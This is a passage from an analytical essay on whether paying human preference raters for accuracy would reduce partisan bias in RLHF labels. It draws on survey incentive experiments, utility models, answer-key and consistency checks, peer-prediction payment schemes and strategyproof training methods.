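This doesn't mean the original verdict was wrong on nearly a fifth of the prompts. Consistency and severity may go together partly because of the scale. A rater who scores every dangerous prompt between 90 and 100 can never give two of them scores 15 points apart, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. The check in PluriHarms also used only seven pairs of prompts and 100 raters. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

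Removing disagreement among raters can even make a model worse. Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings combined in different ways. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, and using the majority's verdict reduced it by 0.158. Using only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, though this left fewer examples to learn from. Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per response, so the number of examples can't explain the difference between them. The minority's ratings apparently contained useful information.

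Ghafouri and colleagues' most relevant result for partisan bias is that a rater's ideology barely predicted how inconsistent she was. If raters in both parties make up labels equally often and essentially at random, those labels make the partisan gap look smaller than it is. Suppose 80 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans would choose response A if they all concentrated, a gap of 0.40. If a quarter of each party's labels are coin flips, the shares become 72.5 and 42.5 percent, and the gap falls to 0.30. A payment that made everyone concentrate could then widen the measured gap, even if nobody became more partisan. A company that saw this might wrongly conclude that the payment had backfired.

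But made-up labels may not be random. A rater with no opinion about two responses might pick the one that is kinder to his party, as a person who doesn't know the right answer does in the model by Bullock and colleagues. The self-consistency check can identify careless raters, but it would miss this one because he would make the same choice the next time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it also misses raters who each interpret a word such as "helpful" consistently but differently from one another.

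### Why comparing groups can't explain a gap

If a larger study confirmed that conservatives rate the same responses as more emotionally aware than liberals do, at least three explanations would fit those ratings. Conservatives might exaggerate to make future models sound less progressive. This is at least possible, because Ali and colleagues told participants that their ratings would train future models. Conservatives might also sincerely notice consideration in replies that liberals find cold. Or they might have a different idea of what considering someone's feelings involves, such as being frank instead of soothing.

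More detailed analysis of the same data would only partly show whether conservatives' higher ratings reflect partisan cheerleading. Researchers could check whether the higher ratings are concentrated on the responses that the model wrote as a Republican voter. If they are not, cheerleading becomes less likely. If they are, conservatives may be cheering for their side, or they may sincerely like responses that share their outlook, as most people do.

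To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the raters' reasons for answering, for example by paying some of them for accuracy. None of the studies of raters described here varied the reward for accuracy, so their data can't show how much payment would change any political gap.

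## How a rater's task differs from a survey question

Any forecast of how payment would affect preference labels has to start from the experiments with surveys and headlines, where paying for correct answers removed about a third of the partisan gap. But comparing two chatbot responses differs from answering a survey question in at least six ways. Raters can look up facts, which makes payment more effective, but most of the other differences make it less effective.

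### Comparisons with no correct answer

Researchers who paid for correct answers chose questions that had correct answers, but chatbot users can ask anything. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, use climate policy to distinguish questions of fact from questions of value. Whether climate change is occurring is a question of fact, while whether to favor carbon taxes depends on a person's values. Many prompts combine the two. For example, whether a carbon tax has been worth its cost depends on how far emissions fell, which is a factual question, and on whether that reduction justified higher fuel prices, which is a value judgment.

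| Kind of question | Example | What an answer key can settle | Likely effect of paying for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Is climate change occurring? | Which response is correct | Similar to the effect in surveys |
| Mixed | Has a carbon tax been worth its cost? | The figures, but not the verdict | Smaller, because raters can agree on the figures and still disagree |
| Value | Should the government tax carbon emissions? | Nothing | Raters agree more with the payer, but not because they are more accurate |

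A company would have to read each pair of responses, not just sort the prompts into factual and value questions, to decide whether the pair had a correct answer to pay for. Two responses to a factual prompt may both be correct and differ only in tone, and a response to a value question may contain an invented statistic.

Value questions can produce large gaps between opposing sides. Stray and colleagues asked each of 7,434 Americans for their position on four of 20 contested issues and had them rate one AI response on each of the four. On a scale from 0 to 1, responses written from the conservative side received an average approval of 0.74 from people on that side and 0.48 from their opponents. Responses written from the liberal side received 0.75 from people on that side and 0.47 from their opponents. These gaps of 0.26 and 0.28 are larger than the average of about 0.19 in Graham's survey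 data, but the comparison is rough because Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on each issue, not by party.

Paying raters for correct answers could do little to narrow these gaps, but changing the AI's response could narrow them. When the AI gave each side one short paragraph, approval was 0.68 on the conservative side and 0.69 on the liberal side.

Factual errors explain only some of the disagreement between raters, even on ordinary prompts. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. They read samples of the pairs that had divided raters and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Errors, including invented facts, contributed to 14 percent of the disagreements in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. Length contributed to 38 and 44 percent. In one case,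 raters chose between 356 words and 53 words of advice on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. If political prompts resemble these, an answer key would be relevant to about 14 to 24 percent of disagreements.

### One label for several judgements

A label on a factual prompt covers tone, completeness and political stance as well as correctness. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One response tells the user to see a doctor at once and mentions diabetes and brain tumors. Another also recommends a doctor, but in a soothing tone. Raters will choose differently depending on whether they care most about accuracy, referring people to experts or keeping patients calm, and their labels don't show which of these mattered.

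Payment is less effective against partisan bias in rating than in surveys, because a rater can still justify a partisan choice by tone. Also, if the company pays only for choosing the more accurate response, raters have a reason to ignore everything else in the guidelines.

People are not good at judging accuracy separately from other qualities, which is a problem for the obvious remedy of asking about accuracy on its own and paying only for that answer. Coyne recommends splitting labels into separate qualities, but for other reasons. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether they approved of a response, and whether it was biased, was fair, summarised the issue well and included their own view. The answers correlated strongly. On average, participants found responses that argued for their own side at least as fair as the balanced ones. Earlier research on news found that people barely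 distinguished accuracy from fairness, completeness and honesty.

Paying raters for correct answers might help, because it gives them a reason to consider accuracy separately. But judging accuracy better may do little to improve the overall label, just as payment hardly affected which headlines people wanted to share.

### Looking up the facts

Researchers who measure political knowledge usually want to know what people remember, so they treat looking up the answers as cheating. Looking them up is common, and Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) report search rates as high as 41 percent in some groups of participants. *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys* describes five studies in which strongly worded instructions reduced searching by about two thirds, and many of the people who did search lied about it.

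An AI company has no reason to object when raters look up answers. If a Republican rater sincerely believes that unemployment fell only to 7 percent, and a bonus leads him to check the official figure, the payment has corrected an error that it usually can't correct in a survey. This is the clearest way payment could work better on raters than on survey respondents.

Some evidence suggests that paying people for correct answers makes them look the answers up. *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs* describes experiments in which some respondents earned money for accurate estimates of average earnings and of public spending on schools. Payment had no effect on the earnings estimates but improved the school spending estimates, probably because more people searched online. But encouraging people to use a search engine produced very similar results. Extra time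 can also substitute for payment. Prior and Lupia paid some of their 1,200 American respondents for correct answers and gave others more time, and these treatments raised the number of correct answers by 11 to 24 percent.

A bonus also has to make up for the time a search takes. Suppose a rater earns 50 cents for a comparison that takes three minutes. If she spends another two minutes searching, she gives up about 33 cents of other work, so a 10-cent bonus won't persuade her to search unless she cares about accuracy anyway. Most people in the experiment with science posts used no outside source even when they could earn a bonus. A company that wants raters to check facts would probably do better to tell them to check and pay them for the time.

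### Incentives that raters already have

In most of the survey experiments, people in the control group earned the same whatever they answered. Raters, by contrast, may lose work if their labels look poor. When OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, it generally turned down candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time, according to Coyne. Companies can also include comparisons whose answers they have already written. Practice varies, and in its early work Anthropic excluded only a few people who performed very poorly.

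Where such checks exist, raters already have an incentive to answer correctly, so a bonus should achieve less. In the earlier example where both parties gave "rose" a probability of 0.30, an incentive of I = 1 cut the gap from 0.60 to 0.20. If the fear of losing work already gives raters an incentive of that size, an equal bonus can remove only the remaining 0.20. But nobody outside the companies knows how often these checks cover political prompts. A rater who expects them only on coding and arithmetic has no more reason than a survey respondent to be careful about a president's record.

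An experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) gives a little support to the idea that bonuses add less in annotation work. Participants' task was to check labels suggested by an AI system and correct the wrong ones. They showed a weak tendency to leave errors alone, which saved effort. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference to the quality of their work, but perhaps most people assumed they wouldn't be among the best and ignored the offer. The survey experiments avoided this problem by paying for each correct answer.

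### Raters who want to change the chatbot

A partisan rater has one more reason to favor her own side than a partisan survey respondent does. Her preference labels help to train a product that may have millions of users, whereas a survey answer can at most slightly change a statistic.

People do give up money to influence an AI system, at least when the sums are small. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had participants play 24 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, a partner proposed how to divide $10, and the participant could accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Participants who learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did. In a second experiment, participants who learned that only other people would face the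 AI rejected unfair offers about as often as those who were training it for themselves.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found the same change in behavior across five experiments. The change persisted when participants came back and were told that their choices no longer trained anything. In three further experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants again rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned them more.

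In the 2023 experiments, participants who rejected an unfair offer gave up at most 15 cents, and only if the computer happened to pick that round for payment. Other research on this game has found that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so a larger bonus might well outweigh the wish to shape an AI. The participants were also promoting fairness, which most people would call a good cause, and a rater with the same motive might take extra care to be accurate. But a committed partisan may think a chatbot friendlier to her party is a good cause too.

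In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined two training methods designed for people who want different things from a model. They proved that a rater can sometimes get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences. With one of the methods, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by pretending to care a great deal about some feature of the responses that matters to nobody.

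That is a worst case. One rater among the many who produced Meta's 1.4 million comparisons could hardly change the model alone, and a rater who realised this would have little reason to try. The experiments by Treiman and colleagues suggest that many people don't reason this way, though their participants may have believed they were training the AI more or less alone. Raters' wish to influence the model probably makes payment somewhat less effective on them than on survey respondents.

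### Raters with no American party

Most of the evidence on paying for correct answers comes from the United States, but many raters may live elsewhere. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, based on press reports, that data vendors' staff may be concentrated in a few regions. A rater in another country may not care which American party a response favors. Payment could still encourage her to look up facts about an unfamiliar place, but she would have little partisan bias to reduce.

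Labels could still be biased without a partisan gap. If most raters in one region dislike an American president because of what their local news reports, their labels will lean the same way, and collecting more of them won't help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate how little a large workforce can add when people resemble one another. In their example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together, the raters provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters. The correlation is an assumption, because nobody has measured it among preference raters.

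These raters may also have strong political loyalties in their own countries. Payment might reduce the resulting bias, as it does among Americans, but the American experiments can't establish that.

Party is an imperfect guide to political views, even for American raters. In the data that Stray and colleagues collected, people's positions on labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether they were generally liberal or conservative. On such issues, a company that knew only a rater's party could easily misjudge which response suited her.

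### The utility model for a preference label

Most of these differences fit into the model by Bullock and colleagues. The version below adds two terms. This extension is untested and is not part of their work.

Suppose one of two responses is congenial to the rater. As before, I is the payment and c the pleasure of supporting her party, while p is now the probability she gives to that response being the more accurate one. Let v stand for how much more she values the congenial response for reasons unrelated to accuracy or party, such as its tone or length. If she prefers the other response on these grounds, v is negative. Finally, let g be the satisfaction she gets from pushing the chatbot toward her side. Then:

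value of the congenial response = (1 + I)p + c + v + g

value of the other response = (1 + I)(1 − p)

She chooses the congenial response when:

c + v + g > (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

Payment appears only on the right-hand side, where it multiplies the accuracy term. It can outweigh the rater's enjoyment of cheerleading, her dislike of gushing prose or her wish to influence the chatbot, but it doesn't reduce them.

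Carol, whose c was 0.5, changed her survey answer for any payment above 0.25. As a rater, she now compares the two responses on unemployment. Response B, which has the wrong figure and a dry tone, is the congenial one for her, and she gives it a 30 percent chance of being more accurate. If her honest preference for B's tone is worth 0.4 to her, the payment has to exceed 1.25 to change her answer. If she also wants the chatbot to be less friendly to Democrats, and g is 0.3, the payment has to exceed 2. That is eight times the survey threshold, although her beliefs about unemployment and her taste for cheerleading are the same.

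Payment can also change the label given by a rater with no partisan bias. Fay doesn't care about politics, so her c and g are zero. She too gives B a 30 percent chance of being more accurate, but she values its tone at 0.5. Without payment she chooses B, because 0.5 is more than the threshold of 0.4. A payment of I = 1 raises the threshold to 0.8, and she switches to A. The company may want this because it thinks raters should care more about facts. But the payment has then changed how raters weigh accuracy against tone, which the company could have done in the guidelines, and it would be wrong to count Fay's new label as a reduction in bias.

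On a pure value question, neither response is more accurate, so the honesty part of the accuracy term disappears. Suppose the company writes an answer key anyway. If k is the probability Carol gives to the key favoring her congenial response, she chooses that response when:

c + v + g > I(1 − 2k)

Suppose the three terms on the left still add up to 1.2, and she thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the company shares her view of carbon taxes. Any payment above 2 will make her choose the response she likes less. The company then pays for her agreement without learning anything about the quality of the responses.

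### What raters are supposed to contribute

Whether a rater's choice is correct depends on the instruction as much as the prompt. If a company asks "which do you prefer?", Fay answers correctly when she chooses B, whatever the unemployment rate was. Coyne similarly argues that such a question need not be a request for evidence about anything. A bonus for correct choices changes the question to which response is more accurate, or which one the company prefers. If the company wants either of those questions answered, it should ask directly. It also couldn't measure bias by comparing labels made with and without the bonus, because the two groups of raters would have answered different questions.

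Coyne describes three roles that raters can play. In the extension role, they apply the company's own standards to cases its staff have no time to judge. In the evidence role, they help the company find out something it doesn't know, which may be a fact or the community's opinion. In the authority role, a representative group settles a disputed matter on the public's behalf, and the company has a reason to accept the result even if it disagrees.

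An answer key suits extension, where the company's view is the standard, and evidence about facts, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine. It makes no sense for authority, because people who lose money whenever they disagree with the company can't decide anything on behalf of the public. Coyne therefore advises against checking raters against the company's answers in this role, and also when the company wants to learn what the community thinks.

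Political prompts often require raters to play more than one role. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 presidential election or refuse to answer. The election has a factual winner, so a company could pay raters for spotting a response that names the wrong winner. But Coyne assigns the choice between answering and refusing to the authority role, because it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. If an answer key penalised raters for preferring a refusal, the company would be making that choice for them.

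### From the partisan gap to the average label

Survey researchers want to know how far apart the parties' answers are. A reward model learns from all the raters' labels together, without information about their parties, so the average label matters more than the gap between parties. Payment can change either the average or the gap without changing the other.

Suppose 70 percent of Democratic raters and 40 percent of Republican raters choose response A, a gap of 30 percentage points. Assume that every rater belongs to one of the two parties and contributes the same number of labels, that the company trains on each label separately, and that the reward model fits this pair exactly. A's lead over B in reward is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share of the labels to B's. Suppose also that payment closes a third of the gap, as it does in the average survey experiment.

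| Raters | Democrats choosing A | Republicans choosing A | Partisan gap | All labels for A | A's lead in the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% Democratic, no payment | 70% | 40% | 0.30 | 61% | 0.447 |
| 70% Democratic, payment moves both parties equally | 65% | 45% | 0.20 | 59% | 0.364 |
| 70% Democratic, payment moves only Democrats | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 54% | 0.160 |
| 70% Democratic, payment moves only Republicans | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 64% | 0.575 |
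| Half from each party, no payment | 70% | 40% | 0.30 | 55% | 0.201 |
| Half from each party, payment moves both equally | 65% | 45% | 0.20 | 55% | 0.201 |

If payment shifts both parties' choices equally, it reduces A's lead by less than a fifth. Hiring equal numbers from each party reduces it by more than half without changing any rater's choice. Once the pool is balanced, an equal shift has no effect on the reward model, because the Republicans who switch to A cancel out the Democrats who switch to B.

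Training can magnify even small differences like these. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's idealised case, a change in A's lead multiplies the odds of the chatbot producing A instead of B by e^(change/λ), where λ is the penalty's strength. With a λ of 0.1, the equal movement in the 70 percent Democratic pool would divide those odds by 2.3, and balancing the pool would divide them by about 12.

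If a company uses the majority vote of three raters drawn at random from the unpaid, mostly Democratic pool, A wins 66 percent of the votes instead of 61, and its lead grows to 0.67. Very large panels would choose A nearly every time whether or not the company paid for accuracy, so payment could narrow the partisan gap and leave the training data practically unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models tend to score one response clearly higher even when raters disagreed, and that training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice did not solve this.

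The assumption that both parties move equally is also doubtful for any single factual comparison. If A is accurate, a bonus for accuracy gives Democrats no reason to abandon it, so most of the movement should come from Republicans and A's lead should grow, as in the row where it reaches 0.575. If B is accurate, most of the movement should come from Democrats and A's lead should shrink. Equal movement is more plausible as an average over many comparisons, if the response that suits Democrats is right about half the time.

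Balancing the pool has the opposite weakness, because it reduces A's lead equally whether A is right or wrong. That may be reasonable for a prompt about carbon taxes, where the company might want raters to represent the public. For a prompt about the unemployment rate, it would lower the score of a correct answer because one party dislikes it.

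## Ways to pay raters when there is no answer key

Many political comparisons have no correct answer, but a company can still tie pay to quality. It can mix in a few comparisons whose answers it knows, or check a rater's labels against those of an expert, those of other raters, or the rater's own earlier labels. Most of these checks can catch a rater who clicks at random, but partisan bias is harder to detect because a partisan may read every response carefully.

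### Test items with known answers

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain how a company could find test items in its own data. A trained reward model estimates how likely people are to prefer each response, and the company keeps the pairs on which the model is most certain. Experts can then screen those pairs. The test items should look like the rest of the work, because raters who recognise them may be careful only on those items.

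In one experiment, 90 raters on Prolific each judged which of two responses was safer in nine comparisons. Two of the comparisons were test items, and raters who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 raters, the test items looked like the other comparisons. The other 45 saw the same items with an added instruction to choose a particular response. Among raters whose test items looked ordinary, those who passed got 92.2 percent of the other seven comparisons right, and those who failed got 81.1 percent. With the added instruction, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 percent. The ordinary-looking items seem to separate careful raters from careless ones better, though the samples were small. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

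This way of choosing test items tends to leave out pairs about contested political questions. In the unemployment example, 60 percent of a balanced pool chose response A, so a reward model trained on those labels would not predict A confidently enough for the pair to be selected. If nearly all the raters were Democrats, the model would predict A with much more confidence, and pairs like this one might become test items, in which case the bonus would reward a Democratic preference.

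A company could instead write test items about political facts that official statistics settle. The bonus on these items would pay for correct answers, so the survey evidence applies. The bonus might also affect other factual comparisons, since raters wouldn't know which ones were tests, but the incentive would be weaker. Carol, the Republican cheerleader from the model, changed her survey answer for any payment above 0.25. If one in twenty comparisons were a test, the bonus for each correct test answer would have to exceed 5 to change her answer. She could also easily guess that a prompt about whether to tax carbon was not a test.

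### An expert's labels or the rater's own

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways of checking raters when there is no correct answer. In their model, a rater judges each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. When she is careful, she chooses like a random member of the population, so if 70 percent of people prefer response A, she picks A with probability 0.7. The company wants to know η, the model's only measure of rater quality, so a partisan who judges every comparison carefully would have a perfect η.

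The first method is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons and count how often the two agree. If p is a careful rater's probability of picking A and q is the expert's, then:

probability of agreement = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

When p and q are both 0.7, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone who flips a coin. Liu and colleagues calculated that, in the best case, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to tell the two apart on three of four real preference datasets. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, the company might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, although their labels would need checking too.

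The second method, the self-consistency check, repeats some comparisons. A coin-flipper repeats her label half the time. A careful rater nearly always repeats hers, and the model allows for an occasional change of mind with a small number δ (delta):

probability of repeating the label = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats 95 percent of her labels, so the gap between her and a rater who flips a coin is now 45 percentage points instead of 8. For a rater who is careful 90 percent of the time, the paper's formulas imply that one repeated comparison gives as much information about η as roughly 90 expert checks. This advantage disappears on pairs where nearly everyone, including the expert, prefers the same response.

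Suppose a batch contains only political comparisons in which response A suits Democrats and response B suits Republicans. The expert picks A 90 percent of the time.

| Rater | Repeats own label | Agrees with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat who always picks A | 100% | 90% |
| Republican who always picks B | 100% | 10% |
| Careful rater who picks A 90% of the time | 95% | 82% |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% |

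Both partisans score perfectly on the self-consistency check, better than the careful rater, who sometimes changes her mind. A bonus for consistency could even encourage partisan labels, because "pick whatever is kinder to my side" is an easy rule to apply the same way twice.

On the expert check, the Democrat scores higher than the careful rater, and the Republican scores lower than someone flipping a coin. A Republican who thought hard about each pair and sincerely preferred B would get the same 10 percent. Liu and colleagues think a rater is unlikely to disagree with an expert on most comparisons. That is probably true of ordinary prompts, but I don't expect it to hold for political ones.

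A self-consistency check might detect partisanship if the company swapped the parties when it repeated a comparison. The rater would first judge praise for a Democratic president and later judge the same praise for a Republican with the same record. A rater who dislikes gushing about politicians should reject it both times. The company would need to invent politicians or find real ones with very similar records, and a rater who noticed the swap could fake even-handedness.

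### A single bonus or pay for each check

Liu and colleagues also consider how a company should base pay on these checks. Under a binary contract, a rater earns a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, such as repeating 45 of 50 labels, while a linear contract pays her a little more for each label she repeats.

They compare both contracts with an ideal case in which the company can observe η directly. When the company checks a large number n of labels, its loss relative to this ideal is proportional to 1/√(n log n) under the binary contract and 1/n under the linear one. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 44 percent of its earlier size under the binary contract and 25 percent under the linear one. No other kind of contract reduces the loss faster than the linear one as n grows.

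The loss exists because raters dislike risk. Luck affects how many checks a rater passes, so the company has to pay extra to make the work attractive. More checks should reduce the role of luck, but when pay depends on reaching a threshold, raters reduce their effort until they are just far enough above it to be safe. Earlier theorists favored binary contracts, but they assumed that workers choose between a few fixed levels of effort.

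These results concern only effort. A better contract gives raters a stronger incentive to pass whatever check the company uses. A linear bonus for self-consistency would therefore make partisan raters more careful but not less partisan, and a linear bonus for agreeing with a partisan expert would produce more labels like the expert's.

### Agreement with the majority

A company can avoid hiring experts by paying raters when they agree with one another. This works reasonably well when most raters can see the right answer, but on political comparisons it pays them to guess what the other raters think.

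In the earlier example, 70 percent of the raters are Democrats. Without payment, 70 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans choose response A, so A gets 61 percent of the labels. If each rater earns a bonus, I, for matching another rater chosen at random, choosing A wins the bonus 61 percent of the time and choosing B wins it 39 percent, so switching from B to A raises the expected bonus by 0.22 × I. A Republican whose preference for B is worth 0.1 to him will switch for any bonus above about 0.45.

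His switch makes A more common, which gives the others more reason to follow. Once 70 percent of Republicans choose A, A has 70 percent of all labels, and a bonus above 0.25 is enough to move someone like him. If the bonus is large enough, everyone ends up choosing A. The partisan gap is then zero, so a company that judged the scheme by that gap would consider it a complete success, even though all the labels reflect the majority's politics.

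The effect doesn't depend on whether A is accurate. If the pool were 90 percent Republican, 57 percent of the unpaid labels would favor B, and the same bonus would pull Democrats toward B, the response with the wrong unemployment figure.

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) warns that online workers may follow other people's judgements when the task reveals them. Raters who are paid a bonus for agreeing with others have a reason to guess those judgements even when they can't see them.

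### Truth serums and peer prediction

Economists have designed payments that depend on other people's answers but don't simply reward agreeing with the majority. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 39 percent of raters choose response B. On average, those who chose B predicted that 45 percent of raters would choose it, while those who chose A predicted that 30 percent would. The average prediction across all raters is about 36 percent, so B is more common than expected and its supporters score well, even though they are a minority. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Each person then expects her own answer to be more common than the others predict, so answering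 honestly is the best strategy.

A truth serum could therefore reduce misreporting without an answer key. If Carol privately thinks A is better, she should expect A to be surprisingly popular, and so expect to lose money by cheering for B. But this assumes that the other raters answer honestly. If she expects many Republicans to cheer for B, B may be the surprisingly popular answer instead. A truth serum also would not reduce congenial inference or sincere disagreement, because it rewards raters for reporting what they think, however they came to think it.

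A related scheme, the peer truth serum, pays a worker for matching another worker's answer and pays more when that answer is uncommon. In experiments reported in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014), it corrected systematic errors that combining many workers' answers can't remove, and raised accuracy by up to 80 percent. That is encouraging, but partisans, unlike most workers, have a reason to keep their errors.

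Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for pairwise comparisons that doesn't require raters to predict anything. Suppose a rater says response A is better than B. The company takes a third response, C, and looks at how one other rater compared C with B and another compared C with A. If A really is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. The rater gains 2 points if C beat B but lost to A, loses 2 points if C lost to B but beat A, and otherwise gets nothing. If she had chosen B, the gains and losses would be reversed. When everyone answers at random, the average payment is zero.

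Chen and colleagues tested the payments on existing data in which 249 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. More than 75 percent of them would have earned a positive amount for their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The main test used women of similar age who mostly grew up in the same part of Japan, so that their tastes would fit the assumptions reasonably well.

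The most important assumption is that raters are similar before they see the items. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for judging the quality of chatbot responses but warn that it may fail for polarised political opinions. Suppose all Democrats rank three responses A, C, B and all Republicans rank them B, C, A, where C is a balanced answer. In a pool that is 70 percent Democratic, a Republican loses 0.8 points on average if she honestly chooses B and gains 0.8 if she says A.

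The company could score Republicans only against other Republicans. Honest supporters of B would then earn the full 2 points, but a Republican who had noticed the wrong figure in B would lose 2 points for saying so. Chen and colleagues also propose a payment for social networks that rewards people for agreeing more with a friend than with a stranger. This payment would have much the same effect if the friends belong to the same party.

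*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and calls the assumption of shared starting beliefs the biggest barrier to using peer prediction. It proves that a large and diverse pool can replace this assumption. A thousand raters mostly from one party would be a large pool but not a diverse one in the relevant sense.

Even when the assumptions hold, honesty usually gives the best score only on average. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that this may not be enough to keep a rater honest when a bonus depends on reaching a threshold score. They propose a payment rule for two-option questions under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score.

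### Predicting what the other party will choose

A company could also pay a Republican rater to predict what percentage of Democratic raters will choose A, then check the prediction by counting the Democrats' labels. If 80 percent chose A, a payment of 1 minus the squared error would give her 0.99 for predicting 70 percent and 0.75 for predicting 30 percent.

The payment depends only on the prediction, so she can still choose B herself. It could affect her own label only by making her think about why Democrats like A. That might draw her attention to the correct unemployment figure, but it might equally remind her that she is on the other side. In the headline experiments, predicting their own party's tastes made people less accurate but not measurably more partisan. This is only weak evidence about the effect of predicting the other party's tastes.

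The predictions might be more useful as data. A company with few Republican raters could ask its Democratic raters to predict Republican choices, then check some of the predictions against the choices its Republican raters make. If the predictions were accurate, they would show which responses both sides were likely to accept. If they were poor, the company would at least learn that its Democratic raters misunderstand Republicans.

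### Experiments that varied annotators' pay

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) reports an experiment comparing such schemes in an online labor market, where workers analysed the content of written material. The slides for the paper list 14 conditions. Some workers could earn money for accuracy or for agreeing with others, and some could lose money for inaccuracy or disagreement. Others bet on their own accuracy, saw a personal appeal with a photo, or answered under a Bayesian truth serum.

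Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) reports that two conditions stood out, the truth serum and the penalty for disagreement, while social and psychological appeals had no measurable effect. Both successful schemes gave workers a reason to think about how others would answer, which can improve work on tasks where most attentive people reach the same answer. With partisan raters, a penalty for disagreement would create the pressure to conform described above, so success on ordinary annotation is no reason to trust a scheme on political questions.

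*Bias in the Loop* was a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Everyone earned £1.95, and half could earn another £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10 percent. The offer did not improve their work. It slightly increased the number of corrections, including corrections of figures that were already right.

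The bonus was a weak incentive. Someone with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence from it, about 4 percent of the base pay. Difficulty probably mattered too, because paying people more doesn't help if they can't recognise the error. Participants caught 82 percent of simple slips, such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors they could spot only if they understood the rules for counting emissions.

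Participants' attitudes to AI affected their accuracy more than the bonus did. Those who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The task had a definite right answer and did not involve party politics. The result suggests that a company might improve its labels more by choosing its raters well than by adding a bonus.

### Raters who misreport to steer the model

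The schemes so far assume that raters care about their pay and perhaps about honesty. Some raters may also want to change how the chatbot behaves, and theorists have studied how a company could ensure that these raters gain nothing by lying.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that if no rater can ever gain by misreporting, then in the worst case the resulting model gives the group at most 1/k of the benefit it could have had, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses a well-known result about elections, that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can leave nearly everyone badly off.

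They therefore propose a method that, under extra assumptions, gives approximate protection against lying. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of the responses. Suppose five raters value praise for a president at −1, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. The average is 0.12 and the median is 0.2. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 1, the average rises to 1.92 but the median stays at 0.2. Raters can still gain by lying, but the gain shrinks as each rater supplies more labels.

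The median protects against exaggeration but not against a pool with more raters from one party. If 70 percent of raters are Democrats and the two parties disagree about a feature, the median rater is a Democrat.

In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), Hao and Duan use influence as the reward. A company works with the same raters over time and gives more weight to feedback from those who prove accurate, so a rater who wants to shape the chatbot has a reason to be honest. On political prompts, the company would still need a way to decide which raters had been accurate.

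Other theorists have designed payment schemes that charge people for the effect their labels have on everyone else's outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such schemes often impractical. Even if a company could use them, they would lead raters to report their true preferences but wouldn't make those preferences less partisan.

### Paying for "no clear difference"

In the survey experiments, paying for "don't know" as well as for correct answers narrowed the partisan gap more than paying for correct answers alone. For a rater, the nearest equivalent to "don't know" is the label "neither response is clearly better."

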